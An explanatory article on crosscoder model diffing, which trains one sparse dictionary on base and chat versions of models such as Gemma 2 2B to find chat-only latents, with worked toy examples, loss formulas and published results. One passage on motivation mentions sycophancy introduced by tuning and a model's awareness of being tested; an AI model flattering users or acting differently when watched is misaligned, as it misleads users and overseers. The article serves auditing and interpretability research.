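# Crosscoder Diffing: Finding Features That Exist Only in Chat-Tuned Models

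## Base models, chat models and sparse dictionaries

Crosscoder diffing is a technique for comparing the internal workings of two language models, most often a model before and after its developers turned it into a chat assistant. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), introduced it as preliminary work. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behavior, and it builds on an older tool from that field, the sparse autoencoder.

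### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It may answer a question, but it may just as easily continue with more questions, because some texts, such as exam sheets, list one question after another. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Google trained the base version on about 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, according to *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024).

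Chat-tuning is further training that makes a model normally respond to a question with an answer. For Gemma 2 it had two main phases. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example responses, most of which a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model, trained on labelled preferences between responses, scored what the model wrote, and training pushed the model towards higher scores. The developers also averaged the weights of several tuned models. The chat model has the same architecture as the base model, with the same layers and widths but different weights, so anyone can feed both models the same text and compare their internal states position by position.

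A chat model still continues text, but the text follows a chat template, in which reserved template tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the example of a user asking Gemma "What is Cramer's Rule?" The software sends the model a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, a marker that closes the turn, another line break, a second opening marker and the word "model". The most likely continuation of that string is an answer, and the model produces the closing marker itself when the answer is complete.

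Gemma's developers warn in *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, that text without the template differs from what the chat model saw in tuning and will very likely get worse responses. The markers are conventions that can change between generations. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists new turn markers and adds a "system" role for standing instructions, which earlier Gemma models lacked. Because tuning teaches the model how to use these tokens, they are an obvious place to look for differences between a chat model and its base.

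### Activations, directions and superposition

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its values on a particular text are activations, which vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Because layers add to the stream, a quantity computed in layer 5 can still be there in layer 15.

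Most work in this area assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, a view known as the linear representation hypothesis. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If each concept's direction lined up with a single entry of the activation vector, reading a model would be easy. One could, for example, check entry 731 to see whether the text was about tax law.

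A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect an individual entry of the residual stream to mean anything, since nothing in the architecture favours those entries over any other set of axes.

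The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. To show how networks use this extra room, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five artificial concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

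Packing concepts this way causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a concept that is fully present also looks like each of its neighbours at 31% strength. This is tolerable as long as the neighbours are rarely present at the same time. Rare concepts are therefore better suited to packing, while common ones may need directions with less interference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains. It is less certain how far the toy results carry over to large models, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this.

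### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are rare and lie along many overlapping directions, one way to recover them is to look for a large set of directions of which only a few are needed at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Researchers train it on a finished model's activations to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Much of the literature calls these entries "features", but "latent" is safer because it leaves open whether an entry matches any concept the model represents.

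The SAE works in two stages. Its encoder has a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$ for each latent $i$. It takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with $w_i$, adds the bias, and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation, and for most latents on most inputs it is zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's decoder vector $d_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant vector $b$:

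$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, here in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. Without the decoder length, training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ correspondingly long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

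A toy case with two-number activations makes this concrete. Take three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length 1. Let the encoder weights equal the decoder vectors, set every encoder bias to −0.2, set $b$ to zero and let $\lambda$ be 0.4. Now feed in the activation (2, 0.1):

- The encoder computes 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and the ReLU turns these into 1.8, 0 and 0.
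- The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0).
- The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the loss is 0.77.

The SAE leaves out the small second component because switching on the second latent at 0.1 would remove 0.01 of error but add 0.04 of penalty. It also reconstructs the first component as 1.8 instead of 2. Raising that latent to 2 would remove 0.04 of error but add 0.08 of penalty, for a worse total of 0.81. The L1 penalty therefore lowers even the latents that plainly belong in the sum. Researchers call this shrinkage, and a more damaging version occurs when an SAE reconstructs activations from two models.

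The cause is the difference between two measures of sparsity. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, and L1 is the sum of their activations. In the example, L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.8. If the first component doubles, making the input (4, 0.1), L1 rises to 3.8 while L0 stays at 1. Two latents at 0.9 each have the same L1 as one latent at 1.8, but twice the L0. People usually want a sparse dictionary to have a low L0. But L0 is a count, so it doesn't respond to the small changes in the weights that gradient-based training relies on, and the usual SAE penalises L1 instead. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a companion post to the paper by Minder and colleagues, traces several of the crosscoder's early troubles to this substitution.

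Two further numbers describe a trained dictionary. The fraction of variance explained measures how much of the variation in the activations survives reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that returned the average every time would score 0. Density (or feature density) belongs to a single latent and is the share of tokens on which it fires. The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0.

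On Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average latent in the largest dictionary was active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. The reconstructions explained a respectable 65% or more of the variance, but up to 35% could remain in the error term, and that part may be important. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

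The latents that do fire are often far easier to interpret than neurons. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. The neuron that behaved most like it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They chose the Arabic latent because it was easy to check, so it is weak evidence about the average latent. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could also reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. To test this, Bricken and colleagues removed the latent's contribution while the model ran, and the model's predictions of Arabic script got worse. Another intervention is steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction during generation and watches how the output changes. Such interventions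 are the main evidence that a latent matters to the model.

### Model diffing

An SAE with millions of latents is still a lot to read, and each new model needs its own. Programmers face a similar problem with large codebases, and they usually read a "diff", a list of the lines that changed since the last version, rather than rereading everything. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues trace the proposal to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which hoped to make safety audits easier by reviewing how a model differs from one already in use. Chris Olah, a member of that team and later a co-author of the crosscoder note, also pitched it at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019.

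Researchers had compared networks long before that, but mostly by computing how similar two networks' representations were overall. A similarity score can show that two models differ, but not which concepts account for the difference, and auditors are mainly interested in those concepts.

The main argument for diffing a chat model against its base is that tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so Minder and colleagues expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to study than the whole model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2% as much. However, this argument infers a small change from a small amount of compute, and it is weak for newer models that use much more compute after pretraining. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported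 a post-training compute budget more than 10% the size of the pretraining budget. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, its 2026 model built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Another reason to diff models is that tuning often introduces behaviours that developers worry about, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Ordinary evaluations catch a bad habit only if someone thought to test for it, but a diff might reveal one that nobody had in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) stress this use in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, and suggest that diffing could have flagged the overly sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. In practice, Anthropic has used model diffing for the system card of Claude Sonnet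 4.5, to track how behaviour that reflects awareness of being tested emerged during training.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* acknowledges that base models can probably be sycophantic too. Tuning may mainly change how often this happens and what triggers it, so a difference in behaviour need not come from a new concept inside the model. The crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once, addresses the narrower question of what a chat model represents that its base model does not.

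## How one crosscoder is trained on two models

To diff two models, researchers train one dictionary on activations from one layer in each model, so that latents are matched during training. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and matching their latents afterwards is hard, because SAE training involves chance and two runs can divide up similar activations differently. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem between the layers of a single model, where a concept that persists through ten layers can turn up as ten separate latents. They addressed it by training one dictionary on all the layers together.

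### One token's path

The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B split text into the same tokens, for example the question "What is Cramer's Rule?" from Google's template example. A researcher runs both models on the question and records the residual stream at one layer. For the question mark, this gives two vectors of 2,304 numbers, one from each model.

Write $x$ for the text up to and including the current token, and $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$ for the two activation vectors. For each latent $j$, the crosscoder has two encoder vectors, $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$, and one bias, $b_j$. It computes

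$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Each model contributes a dot product, and the result, $f_j(x)$, is a single number that serves both models. To rebuild the activations, the crosscoder uses two decoder vectors per latent, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and one constant vector per model, $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{chat}}$:

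$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}$$

$$\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The two-number activations from the earlier toy SAE can illustrate this. In this example, the base activation is (2, 0), the chat activation is (2, 1.5), both encoder biases are −0.2, and both constant vectors are zero. Latent 1 has the encoder vector (0.5, 0) and the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models. Latent 2's encoder and decoder vectors are both (0, 1) for the chat model and both (0, 0) for the base model.

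- Latent 1's activation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.
- Latent 2's activation is 0 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.
- The base reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 1.3 × (0, 0) = (1.8, 0).
- The chat reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 1.3 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 1.3).

Latent 2 is active, but it adds nothing to the base reconstruction. It is a chat-only latent in miniature.

A crosscoder treats a concept as the same in two models if it is active on the same tokens in both, even if the models use different directions for it. A latent's two decoder vectors can therefore differ in direction as well as length. They can even have different numbers of entries, which let Jiralerspong and Bricken compare models with different architectures.

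Because both models share each latent's activation, a latent cannot be on for one model and off for the other. If tuning led the chat model to detect rudeness in more places than the base model does, no single latent could match both patterns, and the crosscoder would need several. The encoder reads from both models even when a latent writes to only one, so base activations can help switch on a latent that only the chat decoder uses. Researchers therefore sort latents by their decoder vectors, not their encoder vectors.

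Some changes may not show up in any latent. A commenter raised this possibility under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), the post in which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues released a crosscoder for the two Gemma models. If tuning switches a concept on permanently, its contribution is the same on every token. Storing that contribution in the constant vector $b^{\text{chat}}$ adds the least to the training loss, because the vector isn't penalized.

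### The loss

Training adjusts the encoders, decoders, biases and constant vectors to make this loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert h^{\text{base}}(x) - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}}(x) - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the L1 penalty on using latents, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the toy case the errors are 0.04 for the base model and 0.08 for the chat model. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × (1.8 × 2 + 1.3 × 1) = 1.96, and the loss is 2.08.

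Anthropic's researchers use this form. Minder and colleagues write $\mu$ for $\lambda$, and their printed formula halves the two errors and does not square them, so values of the coefficient are not comparable between projects.

The formula weights the two error terms equally, but the model with longer activation vectors tends to have larger errors and so more influence on training. Minder and colleagues observed longer activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. To correct for this, Kissane and colleagues' code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, rescales each model's activations separately to an average length of 48, the square root of 2,304.

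### Adding the two decoder lengths

Apart from its penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activation vectors, concatenated into one vector of 4,608 numbers. An ordinary SAE would penalize each latent according to the norm of its whole decoder vector, while the crosscoder uses the sum of the norms of the two halves, one for each model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues call summing the norms a key design choice, because a single norm over both models does not produce latents that belong to only one of them.

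Let $a$ be the length of a latent's base decoder vector and $c$ the length of its chat decoder vector. Per unit of activation, and leaving out $\lambda$, the penalty is $a + c$ in the crosscoder and $\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}$ in the stacked SAE. A latent with lengths (1, 0) has a penalty of 1 in both. Extending it to the other model, so that its lengths are (1, 1), raises the penalty to 2 in the crosscoder but only to 1.41 in the stacked SAE, so the stacked SAE penalizes sharing less.

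The difference is sharpest when one of the lengths is already small. The pressure on $a$ is the derivative of the cost with respect to $a$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(a + c) = 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\sqrt{a^2 + c^2} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + c^2}}$$

| Lengths (base, chat) | Cost, sum | Cost, stacked | Pressure on base length, sum | Pressure on base length, stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
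| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.005 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1.00005 | 1 | 0.01 |

A penalty on the sum of the norms pushes the base vector toward zero as strongly at a length of 0.01 as at a length of 1, whereas the push from a penalty on the stacked norm weakens as the vector shrinks.

Whether the base vector reaches zero depends on how much it improves the reconstruction. Suppose a latent's direction is present in the base model's activations with average strength $s$ on the tokens where the latent fires, and its base decoder vector has length zero. Lengthening the vector by a tiny amount $\delta$ would reduce the squared error by about $2sf\delta$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. Under the sum, it would also raise the penalty by $\lambda f\delta$. The change therefore lowers the total loss only if $s$ is greater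 than $\lambda/2$. Below that threshold, the best length is exactly zero.

With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so latent 2's base vector would still be zero if the base activation in the toy case were (2, 0.15) instead of (2, 0). A stacked norm would give that vector a length of about 0.10, assuming the same activation of 1.3 and a chat vector of length 1. It would give the vector some length for any nonzero second component, however small, because the first small step away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty.

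This threshold is convenient if the trace is only interference from other concepts. If the base model does have the concept at low strength, the threshold causes an error called complete shrinkage. Real training moves in finite steps, so the lengths end up very near zero but seldom exactly zero.

Adding the lengths also makes the penalty equal to the total penalty for two separate SAEs with the same latents, so Lindsey and colleagues could compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs. They acknowledge that the stacked norm gives a better trade-off overall between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and suggest it may be preferable when nobody needs model-specific latents or a direct comparison with SAEs.

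The choice may matter less without an L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and uses the decoder lengths only to rank latents. Ranking by the stacked norm was no better than ranking by the sum.

### Training on Gemma 2 2B

Kissane and colleagues released their crosscoder in October 2024, the same month as Anthropic's note. Minder and colleagues later trained a larger one with the same L1 method. Both groups took activations from the middle of the network, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. Minder and colleagues call this point layer 13 of 26, but their software counts layers from zero, so the activations come from just after the fourteenth layer. Kissane and colleagues used the same point, which they describe as the input to "layer 14".

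| | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Web text | The Pile | FineWeb |
| Chat text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Tokens | 400 million, half of each kind | 100 million of each kind, used twice |
| Initial decoder length | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average L0 | 81 | 101 |
| Variance explained | about 78% | 84% |
| Chat format | "User:" and "Assistant:" | Gemma's template |

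The token count for Minder and colleagues is based on an ambiguous line in their appendix, which lists "100M tokens" from the web and chat datasets "respectively". This most likely means 100 million from each.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models, was probably included because some latents, such as one for requests to summarise a text, would rarely fire on ordinary web pages. But the conversations may matter less than one would expect. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared small Claude models using pretraining text alone, without chat transcripts, they found only about 20% fewer latents exclusive to one model.

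Kissane and colleagues ran the models on passages of 1,024 tokens and stored the activations in a memory buffer. They shuffled the buffer so that each training batch of 4,096 activations mixed tokens from many passages. They left out the special token that marks the beginning of each text because its activations usually have much larger norms than any others, and they feared that including them would destabilise training or use up latents.

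Minder and colleagues gave their crosscoder 73,728 latents, 32 for every entry in the activation vector. Each latent has two encoder vectors and two decoder vectors, so the crosscoder has about 680 million weights. The released version, Science of Finetuning's *gemma-2-2b-crosscoder-l13-mu4.1e-02-lr1e-04*, is a 2.72 GB file, which is the right size for that many 32-bit numbers.

**Initialisation.** Every latent starts with the same weights for both models, and each decoder vector starts as a copy of the matching encoder vector. The crosscoder therefore begins with no differences between the models, and any gap in decoder length develops during training. Minder and colleagues describe the starting length of the vectors as crucial for training to converge, and used 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for the BatchTopK one. A good value for one training rule can evidently be a poor one for another,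 even on the same two models.

**Sparsity.** An L1 crosscoder has no setting for L0, so researchers have to find a penalty coefficient that gives the L0 they want. Minder and colleagues aimed for an L0 of 100. With a coefficient of 0.04, L0 on held-out text was 112.5 after the first pass through the data. They raised the coefficient to 0.041 for the second pass, after which L0 was 101. The variance explained fell from 84.6% to 84.4%, and about 8% of the latents were dead. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variance at a similar L0.

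Variance explained does not measure how much the missing part matters to the models. Kissane and colleagues therefore also replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The prediction loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. In the usual natural-log units, this means the probability given to the correct token fell by more than a third on a typical token. They also report that the crosscoder recovered 95% of the loss, but this is relative to replacing the activations with zeros, which does enormous damage to a model. They considered the crosscoder good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

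**Compute.** Minder and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper would take about 180 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip. Training is a small part of this. Collecting the activations takes 8 hours per model, and training a crosscoder takes 10 hours on an A100, the previous generation of chip. Much of the rest is analysis, such as finding the texts that activate each latent most strongly, which takes 6 hours per crosscoder. The estimate excludes experiments left out of the paper. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, required 150% to 200% more compute.

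Nobody has shown that these settings are the best. Kissane and colleagues chose theirs from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically, and Minder and colleagues say they cannot predict the effect of changing the dictionary's size or sparsity. Later work has kept the shared latent activations and separate decoders while changing other parts. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, average the two encoders' outputs instead of adding them, and apply BatchTopK to the result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) builds on the standard crosscoder to compare models before and after tuning on narrow tasks.

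### Formatting conversations for a base model

Crosscoder training requires both models to read the same tokens, but the base model was never tuned to use the official chat template. Kissane and colleagues found that the template "often breaks the base model", so they wrote the conversations as plain text, with "User:" before each instruction and "Assistant:" before each reply. A base model can follow this format like any other transcript.

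The researchers were not sure that leaving out the official chat template's tokens was a principled choice. If some of what chat-tuning adds is active mainly on those tokens, a crosscoder that is never trained on them cannot learn it. They decided against using the template for the chat model alone because the two models would then have received different tokens before each message.

Minder and colleagues kept Gemma's template for both models, and many of their chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. They found fewer chat-only latents in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder and suggested the plain format as one possible reason. The comparison can't show whether the format was responsible, because that crosscoder also had less than a quarter as many latents and was trained on different web text.

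The official template could also bias the result in the other direction. If the base model's activations are abnormal after a marker it rarely or never saw in training, that abnormality will account for part of the difference between the two models, and a crosscoder cannot separate it from what the chat model learned. A useful check would be to train two crosscoders on data that differs only in chat format and see which chat-only latents appear in both.

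## Sorting latents by decoder norm, and the first results

Researchers infer whether a latent in a trained crosscoder belongs to only one model by comparing the lengths, or norms, of its two decoder vectors, one for each model. Training shrinks a decoder vector that does little to help reconstruct its model's activations.

Only the ratio between the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors matters. Doubling both vectors while halving the latent's encoder weights and bias halves its activation but leaves the reconstructions and the L1 penalty unchanged. A base vector of length 0.3 is therefore long or short only relative to the chat vector.

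### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm turns this ratio into a score from 0 to 1. It exists in two published forms. With $a$ for the length of the base vector and $c$ for the length of the chat vector, Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger of the two:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c - a}{\max(c, a)}\right)$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both. For the chat model, that gives:

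$$R^{\text{chat}} = \frac{c}{a + c}$$

*Delta-Crosscoder* also uses the second form, but written for the base model, so a score near 1 in that paper marks a base latent. Lindsey and colleagues describe the comparison only in words, but later papers credit them with both forms.

In both forms, a latent scores 1 if its base vector has length zero, 0.5 if the two vectors have equal length, and 0 if its chat vector has length zero. The forms give different scores between these points. For a chat length of 1.0 and a base length of 0.2, the first gives ½ × (1 + 0.8/1.0) = 0.90 and the second gives 1.0/1.2 = 0.83.

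| Base length (chat length 1.0) | Difference over maximum | One length over the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both scores decrease as the base vector gets longer, so they rank latents in the same order. Either one works for finding the most extreme latents. The choice matters when using a fixed cut-off, because the first score places more latents near the ends of the scale.

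### Where to put the cut-off

The usual cut-off for a chat-only latent is 0.9. Minder and colleagues use it with the first formula, and they call latents base-only from 0 to 0.1 and shared from 0.4 to 0.6. They reserve "chat-specific" for chat-only latents that pass further tests. At exactly 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector, so the latent still adds to the base reconstruction every time it fires, at a fifth of the strength. "Chat-only" is therefore a loose term. With the second formula, the same cut-off would admit base vectors only up to a ninth of the chat vector's length.

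Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use stricter cutoffs, counting a latent as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. In the second form, which Jiralerspong and Bricken credit to them, these cutoffs mean that one decoder vector is less than 1/19 as long as the other.

A fixed cut-off is awkward if few latents reach it. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they took the 500 most extreme latents on each side instead. The median score on the Llama side was 0.884, so fewer than half of those latents would pass a cut-off of 0.9 on the formula they used, though more than half would pass it on the other formula.

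*Delta-Crosscoder* goes further and examines only the top three latents, on the grounds that the effects of narrow tuning are typically in one or two. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits the cut-offs separately for each training run with a mixture model, which treats the scores as coming from several overlapping groups. This suits runs whose scores are spread differently, but the same label then means different length ratios in different runs, which makes the counts hard to compare.

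The score also depends on how long the activations are. Minder and colleagues note that Gemma's chat version has longer activations, which shift their whole distribution of scores toward the chat end. If the chat activations were 25% longer and otherwise identical, a perfectly shared latent would have decoder vectors of length 1 and 1.25, and the first formula would give it a score of 0.60, at the edge of the shared band. Rescaling each model's activations before training removes the average difference in length.

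The score doesn't depend on direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length get 0.5 and count as shared even if they point in opposite directions. Researchers therefore check direction separately with the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions.

### The first two experiments

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder diff of a tuned model against its base. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, to see whether it could separate features the models share from features only one of them has. The relative decoder norms formed three clear groups, with a large one in the middle and a small one at each end. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, so the two end groups together made up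 at most 1% of the dictionary.

They then compared the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors. In almost all cases the vectors were highly aligned, which they took as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the similarity was very low or negative. They suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate in depth. This group is about as large as either set of model-specific latents, and sorting by decoder norm alone would miss it.

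In their much smaller crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues also found three clusters.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Kissane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3 Sonnet and its base | Gemma 2 2B, chat and base |
| Latents | 1 million | 16,384 |
| Specific to the chat model | 4,000–5,000 | about 225 |
| Specific to the base model | 4,000–5,000 | about 60 |
| Chat group as a share of all latents | 0.4–0.5% | 1.4% |

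The near-equal groups in Claude did not appear in Gemma, and Kissane and colleagues were unsure whether the model or their training setup caused the difference. The two experiments agree on decoder direction. In Gemma, the vast majority of latents with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 had highly aligned decoder vectors, again with some exceptions whose alignment was near zero or negative.

Chance can't explain that alignment, because two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Training a crosscoder doesn't automatically produce it either. Lindsey and colleagues also trained one within a single model, on the residual stream before an MLP layer (a part of the network that processes each token separately) and on that layer's output. Latents shared between those two places were only weakly aligned on average, and their alignment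 varied a lot. The close match between base and chat directions is therefore evidence that most concepts keep roughly the same direction after tuning.

Later work qualifies this result a little. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller Claude models and found similarities that peaked near 1 but had a broad tail reaching into negative values. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma, and 90% of the shared latents had a similarity above 0.9 in the L1 crosscoder, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK one. Both crosscoders used the same models and layer, so how aligned the shared latents look depends partly on the training rule.

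The counts are even less stable. When Minder and colleagues re-sorted the latents of Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder with their own formula and cut-offs, they got 265 chat-only latents, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 in none of the three bands. Both exclusive groups are larger than in the original post, probably in part because the code behind the post, *crosscoder model diff replication*, divides by the sum. The three groups are also less clearly separated than they look in the histogram, since the latents that fit no band outnumber the exclusive ones by almost four to one.

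By the same criteria, the larger L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on the same two models has 3,176 chat-only latents. That is twelve times as many, from a dictionary only four and a half times the size. The count therefore depends on the crosscoder as well as the models, so it would be wrong to say that "chat-tuning added 225 concepts to Gemma" even if all 225 were genuine.

### What the three clusters seemed to show

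Separate peaks at 0 and 1 suggest that tuning leaves most concepts alone, adds some and removes others. If tuning instead changed most concepts a little, as one might expect because it adjusts existing weights, the relative norms would form a single hump around 0.5 that thins out toward the ends. Lindsey and colleagues started with the first interpretation, in which model-specific latents are features the model learned or forgot during tuning.

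The idea was attractive because, if it held, the effect of chat-tuning on Gemma's middle layer could be described in a list of a few hundred entries, short enough for one person to read. It also fitted earlier findings that tuned models mostly reuse the mechanisms of their base models. The replication had found the same pattern in a different company's model, using a dictionary about a sixtieth of the size.

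The researchers openly gave reasons for doubt from the start. Lindsey and colleagues called their examples "cherrypicked" and the overall picture mixed. They said that most of the model-exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, although they often found clear ones by looking at latents active on particular tokens of interest. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of exclusive latents and showed the most interesting. They found that latents in the base group were often hard to understand at a glance, while the shared latents were often easier to interpret.

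Hand-picked examples are also weak evidence because half of the tokens in Kissane and colleagues' training data came from chat transcripts, so any reasonably large group of latents would probably include a few about conversations. In both experiments, some of the base-only examples concerned dialogues with an assistant too, which is odd if chat-tuning is supposed to add such latents.

The clusters alone don't show which concepts a model lacks. If a latent contributes to only one model, its decoder vector for the other model should shrink toward zero. Minder and colleagues ask whether the converse holds, that is, whether a base vector of length zero means that the base model lacks the concept. The toy crosscoder from earlier shows that it doesn't have to, because latent 2 would get a perfect score of 1 even if the base activation contained a weak trace of its direction.

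The replication doesn't rule out that the L1 loss helps create the pattern, because the Claude and Gemma experiments both used that loss. The crosscoder around the MLP layer also produced three clear peaks, with no tuning involved. That result is ambiguous, since an MLP layer may well compute new concepts, but it shows that the histogram's shape isn't specific to chat-tuning.

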